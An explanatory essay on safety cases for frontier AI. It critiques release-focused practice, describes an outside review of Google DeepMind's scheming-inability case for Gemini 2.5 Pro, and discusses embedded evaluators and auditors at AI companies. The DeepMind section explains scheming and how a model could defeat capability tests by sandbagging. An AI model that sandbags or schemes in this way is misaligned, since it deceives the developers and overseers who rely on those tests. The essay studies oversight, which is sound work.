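Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that researchers on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have relied on the reputation of safety cases without adopting enough of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. Much of the work on frontier AI instead concerns whether to release a finished model. They draw an analogy with aircraft, which are safe because of careful engineering decisions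 throughout development, not just because the test planes did not crash.

They also criticise a published template for supporting the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. This omission is serious because poor performance on 50 hacking exercises might show either that a model cannot hack or that the exercises were unlike real attacks, and only an argument could explain why the second possibility is unlikely.

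The comparison with aircraft is harder to apply because an engineer can often calculate how a thicker fan blade will behave, while an AI developer often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model. Evidence about development may therefore prove less for a model than for an engine, but it is still useful. A developer that kept recipes for nerve gas out of the training data has better reason to expect that the model can't produce them than one that only watched the model refuse to answer. Buhl and colleagues had also noted that some industries start their safety cases before development, though they used release as their main example.

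### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model, when used inside Google, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both a basic understanding of its own situation and the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

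A scheming model would need both abilities, so showing that a model lacks either one would be enough to rule out scheming. If Google were 90% sure that the model lacked each ability, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one. But a model could make both results wrong by deliberately doing badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Because of that possibility, Google's confidence might be little more than 90%.

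Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a Google DeepMind safety case, trying to show that the system was not safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google had not ruled out sandbagging and that the tests of stealth were less independent than a reader might assume from their number.

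Some of the most basic problems were in the claim itself. Google had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It also had not said whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of its roughly 185,000 employees. A model that helps a few researchers write code can do much less damage than one that can change Search or Android.

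The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million when a software error sent out millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks without anyone hiding it.

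Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were both accidents, while the safety case was about deliberate behaviour. The CrowdStrike example is still a strong objection, because if a mistake can get past ordinary checks and do that much damage, a model might not need exceptional stealth to do the same on purpose.

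Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on the tasks Google had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally, and found that this made them examine it more carefully but did not produce directly useful results.

The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with Google, which may have had unpublished documents that answered some of their questions. They also could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to approve the model or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for approval. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. Google had also published its tests, which gave the reviewers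 much more to criticise than a favourable conclusion alone would have.

### Authors who want the system to pass

On 2 September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the task as a paperwork exercise. The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

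The safety engineer Nancy Leveson sees this danger in the method itself, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues tried to do with Gemini.

The benefits office could ask a second team to write a counter-case arguing that the system's decisions are unlawful. The team might claim that the system fails people who explain themselves badly, and collect a hundred one-line letters to test that claim. The two teams would make different mistakes, since the team writing the safety case has a reason to overlook faults and the second team has a reason to exaggerate them, so whoever decides whether to launch the system should read both cases. It would also help if the second team did not report to the manager who wants to launch it.

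The Nimrod inquiry recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" to keep attention on the dangers. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. A new name would probably have made little difference to authors who already believed their aircraft was safe.

Safety cases can also be too demanding. An official who has watched the benefits system decide 5,000 files may have good reason to trust it but be unable to write an argument that convinces a stranger. Her confidence comes from thousands of small observations, many of which she no longer remembers. An office that accepted only arguments an outsider could audit might reject a good system, or spend months on documents instead of running tests.

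Some of this private knowledge can become public evidence. The office could ask the official to predict which of 500 new files the system will get wrong. If she predicts well, an outsider can see that she understands its weaknesses, and if she doesn't, she has less reason to trust her own impression. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a company with confidential evidence disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

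Sometimes the insider will still be right but unable to prove it. The office could reasonably act on her judgement in a trial where officials check every refusal. It is much harder to justify asking claimants to lose a week's money because someone they have never met trusts the software without proof.

### Who checks the companies

AI companies have begun to use safety cases in their own decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company require structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

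*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety. After a safety case is written, someone else looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds in time to an urgent safety alert.

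These rules are good on paper. The dissenting report follows Leveson's advice, and the focus on training partly addresses the complaint that AI companies consider only finished models. But the people with vetoes are OpenAI's own executives, who are under pressure to keep up with other companies. Outsiders would learn more about the vetoes if OpenAI published how often anyone had used one.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

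#### Embedded assessors

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies as embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, because some recent incidents arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself. But the argument is sound, since an evaluator who first sees a model the week before its release can't find out what it did during the previous three months.

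Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its programme (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that the group can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

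Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of another of these agreements. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff can examine selected models, their unedited written reasoning, some of OpenAI's private tests and its safety case documents. OpenAI has to approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce is taking no payment and will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

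OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The second restriction could make the public evidence misleading, because if Transluce found that a released model behaved well and an internal one behaved badly, the public would read only about the released model. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. That disclosure could warn readers that evidence was missing, but it would not let them check that evidence.

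OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

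#### The promised auditors

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

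Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work before they know the standards. Until then, they could find out what evidence each company has and which documents they can see.

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who asks awkward questions. Transluce avoids part of this problem by working without pay, but few organisations could do that for six companies year after year. The companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditors.
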